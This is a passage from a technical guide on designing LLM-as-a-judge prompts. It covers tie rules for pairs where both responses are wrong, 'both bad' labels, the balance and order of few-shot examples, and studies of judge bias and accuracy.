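An ordinary tie depends instead on the difference between the responses, and is the right verdict when |q_A − q_B| < d, where d is the smallest difference that justifies preferring one response. Two responses can both fall below r and still differ by d or more. There are four main ways to handle such pairs.

The simplest rule is to call a tie whenever both responses fail. The judge only has to decide whether each response is acceptable, and a wrong response can't win by being more polished. People are also more likely to agree that two answers are wrong than on which is worse. The drawback is that a response with a minor error ties with one that has a much larger error.

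The second rule is to prefer the lesser error, which makes use of that difference. It needs a definition of "lesser", which could be based on the size of the error, the harm it could do, or how much of the task the response got right. A judge biased toward the more polished response can usually find some partial credit to justify choosing it.

A third option is to prefer the response that at least attempts the task. An answer to some other question is no use to the user, so "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2" under JudgeBench's order of priority. But an invented answer then also beats an honest "I don't know". Judges may already favor responses that attempt the task. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs where one response complied with a possibly harmful request, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better. The judge chose the complying response in 68% of them and the refusal in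 18%. In WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they also found 21 prompts where some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Worked examples that reward any attempt could strengthen this tendency.

The fourth rule adds a separate "both bad" label, so that these pairs don't look like ties between good responses. The label lets a developer find the questions that neither model can answer, or leave those pairs out of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that every comparison include both a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether the responses are acceptable. The forced choice would also record which of two bad answers is better. However, the output format would be more complicated, and any software that reads the verdicts would have to handle it.

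Two pairs show how the rules work. In the first, the user asks for 17 × 23, which is 391. One response shows neat working and arrives at 381, and the other is just "401". Both are wrong by 10, so the first two rules give a tie. Both attempt the task, so the third rule also gives a tie, and the verdict under the fourth is "both bad". A judge forced to pick a winner would probably go by the neat working.

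If the evaluation is about teaching or method, the judge could reasonably prefer the wrong response that shows its working, because a student could look through it and find the mistake. But the instructions should then state that working counts, since otherwise the judge is only rewarding the response for looking careful.

In the second pair, the user asks what core temperature makes chicken safe to eat. US food-safety guidance is 74 °C (165 °F). One response says 94 °C and the other says 54 °C, so both are wrong by 20 °C. Following the first would dry out the chicken, while following the second would risk food poisoning. The 94 °C response should win because it is less harmful to users, but only the second rule can give that verdict, and only if "lesser" refers to harm rather than distance from 74 °C.

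The table adds the pair about the capital of Spain, where one response ignores the question.

| Rule | 17 × 23: "381" with working, "401" bare | Chicken: "94 °C", "54 °C" | Capital of Spain: "1+1=2", "Barcelona" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie whenever both fail | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Prefer the lesser error | Tie | 94 °C, if harm counts | Depends on the definition |
| Prefer an attempt | No winner | No winner | Barcelona |
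| Separate label | Both bad | Both bad | Both bad |

### The moving standard behind "both bad"

A "both bad" label depends on how bad responses must be for a voter to choose it, and that threshold can change over time. To study this change, Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis to 1.26 million votes on models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

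The voters had become stricter, though we can't tell from the votes whether they raised their threshold or just noticed more flaws. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared the same voters over time, and changes in the prompts or the website didn't account for it. People's sense of which answer was better held steady, since ties stayed about as common as before and the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner was flat in 2024.

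An LLM judge with fixed weights won't grow stricter by using better models, but its replacement may have a different threshold for "both bad". Worked examples can show roughly where the line is by including one pair that only just deserves the verdict and another that only just does not. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the drift on any one model's pairs disappeared when they subtracted the drift on other pairs of unchanged models. Someone replacing a judge could make a similar correction by having the old and new judges label the same fixed set of pairs.

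### What a blanket tie leaves out

The chicken pair is one case where calling a tie discards useful information. Suppose a developer improves a model so that its wrong answers are no longer dangerous, but it doesn't get more questions right. Under the first rule, the old and new versions tie on every question that both get wrong, so the improvement doesn't show up. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* describes the same kind of loss, which it calls lost resolution, in pairs where both answers are right but one has better support.

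There is some direct evidence that differences between wrong answers are worth keeping. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) used tasks in which they could measure how wrong an answer was, for example by how much longer a route was than the shortest one, or by how many of three blanks the model filled in correctly. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to prefer the less wrong of two incorrect answers. Its remaining errors became up to 9.0% less wrong, and up to 7.0% of its answers became correct, even though the training included no correct answers.

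Getting an LLM judge to identify the less wrong answer is harder. In plain pairwise comparisons of wrong answers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 were right 49.6% and 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing the longer answer did no better. The judges improved when they scored answers on a scale and the researchers kept only the pairs with the largest score differences. The best accuracy in the study was 70.9%. These are old models, and current ones should do better on such simple tasks.

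Landesberg found that a newer judge, GPT-5, was also more accurate when the gap was larger. On pairs where its separate scores had tied, its direct comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the true gap was small and 94.1% when it was large. Those pairs weren't specifically ones where both responses were wrong, but together the two studies suggest a compromise in which the judge calls a tie by default when both are wrong and names a winner only when the difference is large.

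### A combined rule and three examples

The four-step rule needs one more line between its second and third steps:

- If both attempt the task and neither is correct, answer "tie", unless one error would clearly do the user less harm or one response completes clearly more of the task. Do not use length, format or style to break this tie.

The first step still deals with responses that ignore the question. An honest "I don't know" should count as attempting the task, because otherwise it would lose to a dangerous guess at that step. Under the new line, "I don't know, so check the packaging" beats "54 °C" because it does less harm. An "I don't know" ties with an ordinary wrong answer, such as 381. An evaluator who wants to reward honesty more can write instructions that make it beat the ordinary wrong answer too.

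The first worked example teaches the default.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 17 × 23? |
| Response A | **Step 1:** 17 × 20 = 340 • **Step 2:** 17 × 3 = 41 • **Step 3:** 340 + 41 = 381 • **Answer: 381** |
| Response B | 401 |
| Reason | The correct answer is 391. Response A gives 381 because it takes 17 × 3 to be 41 instead of 51. Response B gives 401. Both answers are wrong by 10, and the user can't rely on either. A's working is neat, but it leads to the wrong number, so it does not make A better. |
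| Verdict | Tie |

The reason begins with the correct answer so the judge can check both responses against it, which GPT-4 couldn't do in the book-price case. It also explains why the neat working doesn't count. An example with two bare numbers would be easier to write, but it wouldn't show the judge how to treat neat working that leads to a wrong answer.

On its own, this example could lead a judge to treat any error as grounds for a tie, or to reserve ties for bad responses. The Berlin Wall example helps prevent the first mistake, since one response contains an error and the other wins. It doesn't show that one response can win when both are wrong, so the next example covers that case.

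| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What core temperature should chicken reach before it is safe to eat? |
| Response A | 94 °C |
| Response B | **Safe core temperature: 54 °C.** Food scientists agree that this kills all harmful bacteria while keeping the meat tender. For the best results, check the thickest part with a probe thermometer. |
| Reason | The correct answer is 74 °C, so both responses are wrong by 20 degrees. Following Response A would make the chicken dry. Following Response B could cause food poisoning. A is better because its error is much less harmful, and B's detail and confident tone do not change that. |
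| Verdict | A |

Both answers are off by the same amount, so the judge can't justify its verdict by saying that one number is closer. As in the Berlin Wall example, the more polished response loses.

The third example is a tie between two correct responses.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Name a prime number between 20 and 30. |
| Response A | 29 |
| Response B | 23 |
| Reason | 29 and 23 are both prime, and both are between 20 and 30. The user asked for one number, and each response gives one. Neither is better. |
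| Verdict | Tie |

The two responses here need to be equally plain. If one had headings and a friendly explanation, the last step of the rule would let style decide, and the right verdict would be debatable. An evaluator who never wants style to decide can delete that step and pair a plain response with one that has those features.

With a separate label, the arithmetic example would end in "both bad" and the prime number example in "tie". The chicken example would need two verdicts, "both bad" and a preference for A. This format takes more work to design, but it loses no information.

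### Whether the judge can tell that both are wrong

None of these rules works unless the judge identifies both responses as wrong. If it accepts only one as correct, it names that one the winner, and if it accepts both, it may choose on style or call a tie. That tie would count as the right verdict even though the judge missed both errors, which is another reason to use a separate label for "both wrong", or at least to read some of the judge's explanations.

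LLM judges can be very poor at rejecting wrong answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

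Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

The problem gets worse when the judge has to catch two errors. If it catches each error 25% of the time, and catching one is independent of catching the other, it rejects both responses in only 6% of both-wrong pairs, rejects only one in 38%, and accepts both in 56%. In reality the two won't be independent, since a judge that doesn't understand a question is likely to miss both errors. But even if it always caught both or neither, it would reject both responses only 25% of the time. These figures are rough, because Jain and colleagues had judges assess individual pieces of feedback on one kind of task rather than compare pairs.

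A stricter judge also rejects more correct responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the lowest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Assuming independence again, it would reject both responses in 29% of both-wrong pairs. It would also reject both in about 9% of pairs where one response was right, compared with 1% for the more lenient judge. An example that encourages ties could similarly lead a judge to declare a tie when one response is correct.

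Using several judges helps only a little. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of all 14 judges, they caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Judges have particular trouble with questions they can't answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses to maths, reasoning, business and finance questions, and had people label each one correct or incorrect. They then gave LLM judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. The table shows how well the two strongest judges agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, when they had no reference answer, their own answer, or one written by a human.

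| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Having the judge answer the question first helps when it can get the answer right, as in the base-nine additions. When it can't, its own answer appears to lower agreement, although the samples were small and the drop could be due to chance. A correct answer from a human brought agreement close to the level on questions the judge could answer. Human-written answers also helped weak judges a great deal. In grading responses one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written answers, while GPT-4o reached 0.48 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers.

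The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues found that answers from GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones once people had checked them. They also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning questions in MT-bench were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. With that reference, a judge would mark two responses that both said 3 as wrong. If one said 0 and the other 3, it would probably choose the one that said 0.

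If correct answers are available, the prompt should include the one for each new pair of responses, and the worked examples should show theirs in the same place. The 17 × 23 example could have the line "Reference answer: 391" just after the question. Without a reference answer, a tie example won't help the judge find errors on questions that are too hard for it.

Existing benchmarks don't help much in testing this skill. Every pair in JudgeBench and in the study by Krumdick and colleagues has a correct response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a subset called Ties, made up of 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another. That tests how it handles "red" and "green", but not whether it treats "brown"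 and "pink" as equally wrong. A judge could get a perfect score and still prefer "brown" to "pink" because "brown" came with a confident explanation.

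## Choosing the mix and order of examples

Language models are influenced by the proportion and order of the verdicts in a prompt as well as the content of the examples. A judge that has just been shown several tie examples may call more ties without getting better at recognising them. Even a set of sound examples can make a judge too lenient, too strict or too likely to choose Response A.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the standard formulas. For a judge that accepts or rejects responses, H is the share of right responses it accepts and F is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Its sensitivity d′ and criterion c are

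d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and 0 means it can't. The criterion is its threshold, and a negative value means that it leans towards accepting.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones, and a new set of examples raises those figures to 90% and 70%. The new examples have made the judge more lenient (c falls from −0.14 to −0.90) but have barely changed its ability to tell right responses from wrong ones (d′ goes from 0.78 to 0.76).

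### Majority-label and recency bias

The early evidence comes from GPT-3, which is much older than the judges people use now. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and had it classify new ones as positive or negative. The model tended to predict whichever label was more common in the prompt (majority-label bias) and to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt (recency bias). After three positive examples and then one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. Reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

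Much of the problem was a misplaced threshold. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive because it needed only a probability above 50% to do so. A cut-off of 68% would have made 94% of its answers right. Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", which should get 50% for each label, and then rescaling the probabilities. In one case, "N/A" got 61.8% for "positive". But Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that this correction brought little or no gain in accuracy and increased label bias in models trained to follow instructions. Eight examples made accuracy more even across labels than two or none did, but adding more than eight hardly helped.

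*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format mattered more. This is a reason to doubt that a judge learns everything its examples are meant to teach. It doesn't show that wrong verdicts are safe in a judge prompt, where the examples are supposed to change the standard the judge applies.

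Order still matters for newer models, though probably less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten orders of each of ten example sets on GPT-5 nano and on open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. They did not test the largest commercial models.

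No order of examples is best for every task or model. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of maths problems was only average on another. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) had already found that a good order for one model doesn't carry over to another. An evaluator with about 250 labelled items can search for a good order. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get over 98% of the best available accuracy.

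Most of this work used two labels or topic categories. The closest parallel to A, B and tie is a task in which one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, included this task in a test of five small models. When the prompt had a single example, that example's label significantly affected the performance of most of the models.

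### A label-balance test on a judge

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge also favors the more common verdict in its examples. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected a model's answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The study used four sets of four examples, containing one, two, two and three "yes" verdicts. The judge saw the same answers with each set, so only the examples could change its verdicts.

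The test used 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. According to these labels, the correct verdict was yes for 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers.

| "Yes" examples | NExT-QA: accepted | False accepts, false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | False accepts, false rejects |
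|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33, 30 | 64.0% | 31, 30 |
| 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40, 42 | 61.5% | 35, 39 |
| 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 33, 36 | 66.0% | 32, 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66, 7 | 83.0% | 52, 13 |

With the first three sets, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. With the yes-heavy set, it was 29.5 points too high on NExT-QA and 19.5 points too high on MSVD-QA, and nearly all the errors were false accepts.

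The judge got no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On NExT-QA, it agreed with the human labels on 63.5% of answers with the yes-heavy set and on 59% to 68.5% with the others. Its d′ was 0.84, within the range for the other sets (0.43 to 0.93), but c fell from about −0.1 to −1.1. Agreement alone would not have revealed the change, even though scores on a benchmark using this judge would have been much higher.

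Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect went only one way because the judge already leaned towards "yes", so extra "yes" examples pushed many borderline answers over the threshold, while extra "no" examples first had to cancel the lean. They did not record the probabilities that would confirm this. The lean is also hard to see in their results, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did.

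Only one set was yes-heavy, and two of its four examples were about the order of events, compared with one in each of the other sets. The researchers doubt that the extra example explains the jump, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between types of question. The finding that no-heavy examples did no harm also rests on a single set, and a stronger skew might have had an effect. The study used one small judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so larger judges may react less.

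A separate part of the study shows how much results can depend on which examples are drawn from a larger pool. Across five prompts, each with a different single example, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, a spread of 18 points. One of them beat the zero-shot prompt by 16.1 points, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points, which could be chance. The examples also went to the model that wrote the answers, so the judge didn't cause all of the variation. With four examples per prompt, the spread was 4.2 points once the yes-heavy set was left out. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging results over at least four draws.

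### When a shifted threshold is useful

Moving a judge's threshold can be worthwhile if the judge starts out too lenient or too strict. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges decide whether responses were aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The few-shot prompt added two aligned and two misaligned examples in alternating order, with one clear and one borderline example for each verdict.

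The table compares the judges with and without the examples, under the same instructions. A hit is a misaligned response that the judge flags, and a false alarm is an aligned response that it flags.

| Judge | Misaligned responses caught | Aligned responses wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.49 → 2.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.30 → 2.28 |
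| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.28 → 2.41 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.72 → 1.81 |

Fanar, a Qatari model, caught far more violations with the examples, but mostly because it flagged more responses overall. Its ability to distinguish violations from acceptable responses improved only slightly. It was still a better judge for the purpose, since it had missed three in four violations without the examples. Its safety filter blocked it from judging many responses, so its figures cover fewer cases. The other three judges became a little more lenient with the same examples.

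Raad and colleagues also looked at 711 responses that people had labelled "partially aligned", for which neither verdict is fully right. They scored each judge by subtracting the percentage it called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned. Fanar's score fell from 81.6 to 52.2, while Grok's rose from 5.8 to 17.3. The four judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient, so using the same balanced examples probably won't give different judges the same threshold.

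Examples can also shift the marks an LLM judge gives. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs mark essays by physics students and by AI out of 100. There were 55 scripts of five essays each. Human markers gave an average of 66.3, while the LLMs averaged 52.4 with no guidance and 53.6 with the mark scheme. When the prompt also included five marked scripts, chosen to range from weak to strong, the LLMs' average rose to 64.0. The error of their combined mark fell from 12.9 to 3.2 points.

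The examples didn't improve the ranking of the scripts. The correlation between the combined marks and the human ones was −0.04 with the mark scheme alone and 0.03 with the examples, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A marker who gave every script 66 would also have a small average error but would be no use for ranking. However, the human markers barely agreed with each other (their average correlation was 0.05), so there was hardly any reliable ranking to learn from the examples. The study is therefore good evidence that examples can correct a scale, but only weak evidence that they can't improve a ranking.

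These results suggest that examples may lead a pairwise judge that calls too few ties to call about the right number, but it may still be poor at deciding which pairs should tie.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Some evaluators save money by judging many items in one conversation. The judge's earlier verdicts then stay in the context and can act like extra examples that nobody chose. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models on yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each model judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The model's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where the model was already unsure as on items where it always gave the same answer.

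Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. In a follow-up with two small models, five skewed verdicts in a conversation of fifty had the same effect whether they came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. GPT-3, by contrast, showed a recency bias, although with short labelled examples rather than full exchanges.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", even after an evenly split history. But under the paper's own definition of its score, the same figures show a drift towards "yes", and in a follow-up on code review the probability of "yes" rose after both kinds of skewed history. Adding balanced verdicts to the conversation is therefore not a reliable correction. It is safer to start a new conversation for each pair, with the same instructions and worked examples. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should at least shuffle the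 pairs, so that the judge doesn't see a long run of easy wins for one model.

### A six-example set for A, B and tie

Ahmad and colleagues did not test pairwise judges, so applying their result to verdicts of A, B or tie is an inference. In a pairwise judge, examples could move both the threshold between a winner and a tie and the threshold between A and B. If five of six examples name a winner, the judge may call ties less often. If most of those winners are Response A, it may choose A more often.

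The second risk adds to judges' existing position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports on four judges that compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Judges with this bias most often prefer the first response.

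A set of six examples can include two wins for A, two wins for B and two ties, one where both responses are right and one where both are wrong. Most of these can come from the examples already worked out for accuracy, instructions and ties.

| Place | Example | Verdict | The winner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A country that borders France: "Belgium" or "Spain" | Tie, both right | |
| 2 | Library notice, five sentences | B | Longer and more polished |
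| 3 | Chicken temperature | A | Shorter and plainer |
| 4 | UK capitals | A | Longer and plainer |
| 5 | Berlin Wall | B | Shorter and plainer |
| 6 | 17 × 23 | Tie, both wrong | |

The question about France replaces the one about prime numbers, because keeping the latter would have made both ties maths questions and none of the wins. A judge could then have learned to call a tie whenever a question was about maths. Ahmad and colleagues' yes-heavy set had a similar flaw, since its mix of questions changed along with its verdicts.

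The longer response wins twice and the shorter one wins twice, and each wins once in each position. Both responses are wrong in the chicken and 17 × 23 examples, but only 17 × 23 is a tie. Both are accurate in the France and library examples, and again only one is a tie. The judge therefore can't reach the verdict just by counting errors. The set leaves out the two-sentence version of the library example. An evaluator who cares most about length limits could use it in place of the chicken example. The shorter response would still win twice, but none of the pairs with two wrong responses would have a winner.

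The order is tie, B, A, A, B, tie. Each verdict has an average position of 3.5, and the last two verdicts differ. The last example is a tie because many judges call too few ties, and the last winner is B because judges more often favour A. If a judge calls too many ties, the two ties can trade places with the two A wins. Evidence of recency bias in current judges is limited, but arranging the examples this way takes no extra effort.

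A balanced set of examples won't remove a judge's existing preference for one position, so a position swap is still useful. Guan and Du ask for each verdict in both orders and keep a preference only if the two agree. The worked examples should stay the same in both calls. Suppose they bias the judge towards A. The bias favours one response in the first call and the other after the swap, so the verdicts conflict and the problem is visible. If someone also swaps the responses inside the examples, the bias shifts to B and favours the same response both times, so the verdicts agree because of the bias.

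### Equal shares or the expected share of ties

If two of six examples are ties, ties make up a third of the examples, which may be more or less than their share of the data. Researchers often use the same number of examples for each label, partly because this makes results easier to interpret. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes doing this so that label frequency can't explain an improvement. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of two-label tasks, finds that performance on a label drops sharply when that label has far fewer examples than the other. It recommends balanced examples even for labels that are rare in practice, such as fraud.

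The argument for matching the examples to the data is that a judge should take account of how common ties are. Suppose a third of all pairs are ties, so the odds of a tie start at 1 to 2, and reading a particular pair raises them fourfold to 2 to 1. If only a tenth of pairs were ties, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence would raise them to only 0.44 to 1, so the judge should name a winner. Taking account of how common ties are gives fewer errors overall. But the verdict on a pair then depends on what other pairs are in the evaluation, which is awkward when the aim is to apply one standard to successive versions of a model.

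*Learn to Select* (2025) chooses new examples for each input. A small trained model predicts the input's likely labels, and the method picks examples whose likely labels are similar. With a pairwise judge, this would mean showing more tie examples when the small model predicts a tie. That could help if the prediction is good, but it would reinforce a wrong prediction.

The label-balance experiment can't settle whether examples should be balanced or match the data, because examples with 50% yes verdicts did both fairly well. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers. The difference may also be small in practice. About a third of the votes on Chatbot Arena and Search Arena were ties or "both bad", so a balanced set of six examples with two ties is close to how people vote there.

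When ties are much rarer, matching their share is impractical in a short prompt. If 10% of pairs are ties, a set with one tie of each kind would need 20 examples. Telling the judge the expected share instead is risky. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models, and versions of them post-trained to act as assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. The original models adjusted their answers by less than the stated change justified, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted by more. A judge told that 10% of pairs are ties could similarly overadjust and label almost no pairs as ties.

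Equal shares of each verdict are a sensible starting point, and the evaluator can adjust them after comparing the judge's ties with human labels, both in number and in which pairs are tied. If the judge calls too many ties but mostly picks the right pairs, replacing one tie example with a win may be enough. If it calls the right number on the wrong pairs, changing the mix is unlikely to help, and a reference answer or a stronger judge is a better remedy.

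## How much examples improve agreement with human labels

A balanced set of examples can keep a judge's threshold from shifting, but it may not make the judge more accurate than instructions alone. In experiments that compare prompts with and without examples, the average effect ranges from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of nearly 8. Many of the judges are old models, but the differences between the experiments' results help show when examples are worth adding.

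### Early experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested their three-example prompt on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. The paired answers were often so similar that even people would struggle to tell them apart, so position bias could easily decide the verdict. The table shows three judges' results without and with the examples. Verdicts not included in the table were in the wrong format.

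| Judge | Same verdict after a position swap | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% → 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |

All three judges became more consistent, although GPT-3.5 largely switched from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same, and ties may explain why its consistency rose anyway. One of the three examples was a tie, and a judge that answers "tie" in both orders counts as consistent. If the examples led GPT-4 to call more ties on near-identical answers, its consistency would rise even if it got no better at picking winners. The published figures don't separate consistent ties from consistent wins, so they can't confirm this.

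*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM judge's preferences replace human ones as training data. The judge here was Google's PaLM 2 L, which had to pick the better of two responses and could not declare a tie. It judged 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully and replying harmlessly. The researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics. They tried both a short prompt, which asked little more than which response was better, and a detailed one that resembled the instructions given to human raters. In some versions the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and the examples in those versions included reasoning for it to imitate.

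| Prompt | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | | |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
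| Detailed, with reasoning | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Examples raised agreement with human labels only on harmlessness, and only when the judge didn't write out its reasoning. With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so many of the small drops could be chance. The fall from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight examples is much too large to be chance.

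To check whether poorly chosen examples explained the result, Lee and colleagues drew ten single examples at random and tested each one on the summaries with the short prompt. The best reached 76.1%, the same as the judge with no example. They suggest that PaLM 2 could already identify a good summary, so the examples were unhelpful or distracting.

In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried up to 512 examples. GPT-4o scored another model's answers to 200 school maths problems from 1 to 10, and the researchers checked how often two runs gave an answer the same score. In an initial test without examples, nearly half of the scores differed between runs. Consistency improved as the number of examples grew, then levelled off at 256. Adding more questions and answers without their scores and reasons made almost no difference.

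These results don't show that the scores became more accurate. GPT-4o had written the scores and reasons in the examples during earlier zero-shot runs. GPT-4o also compared the new evaluations with the zero-shot ones, and it increasingly preferred the new ones as the number of examples grew. Song and colleagues argue that scores needn't be perfectly accurate as long as repeated evaluations agree closely. But a judge that gave every answer 8 out of 10 would be perfectly consistent and useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

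### Giving the judge the annotators' examples

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for following instructions, reports the clearest gain on pairwise judging. Four people compared each of 1,752 pairs of responses, covering 11 kinds of task such as rewriting, summarising and fact-checking. They answered "tie" 4.9% of the time. Their guidelines included two worked examples.

The researchers turned those guidelines and their examples into a prompt for Llama 3.1 70B and added a human-written reference response. They measured agreement by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing the judge's verdict with the most common answer of the other three. The judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time with the annotators' examples, 66.2% with examples from another benchmark, AlpacaEval, and 65.6% with none. AlpacaEval's own prompt, also without examples, reached 66.3%.

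The right examples added 2.8 points, while borrowed ones added only 0.6. The annotators had read the same two examples as the judge before they labelled anything, so the examples may have shaped the labels the judge was compared with. Most evaluators who write their own examples won't have that advantage unless they also give them to the people who label the test pairs. The gain can't be much larger on this kind of data, because the annotators agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time by the same measure.

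Neither of the two examples shows a tie. In one, the user asks what type of rifle an AK-47 is. A one-sentence answer beats a paragraph about the gun's history, ammunition and film appearances, because the user didn't ask for those details. In the other, the user asks for the average of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9, which is 4.8. The responses are "The average is 5" and "4.75". Both are wrong, but 4.75 wins because it is closer. This follows the "prefer the lesser error" rule, although the prompt also includes an instruction to call a tie when two responses are similarly good or bad.

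The shorter response wins in both examples, the same fault as in the Berlin Wall and two-sentence library examples. Always choosing the shorter response agreed with the annotators 53.2% of the time, compared with 43.1% for always choosing the longer one, so some of the 2.8 points could come from the examples teaching the judge a mild preference for shorter responses. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

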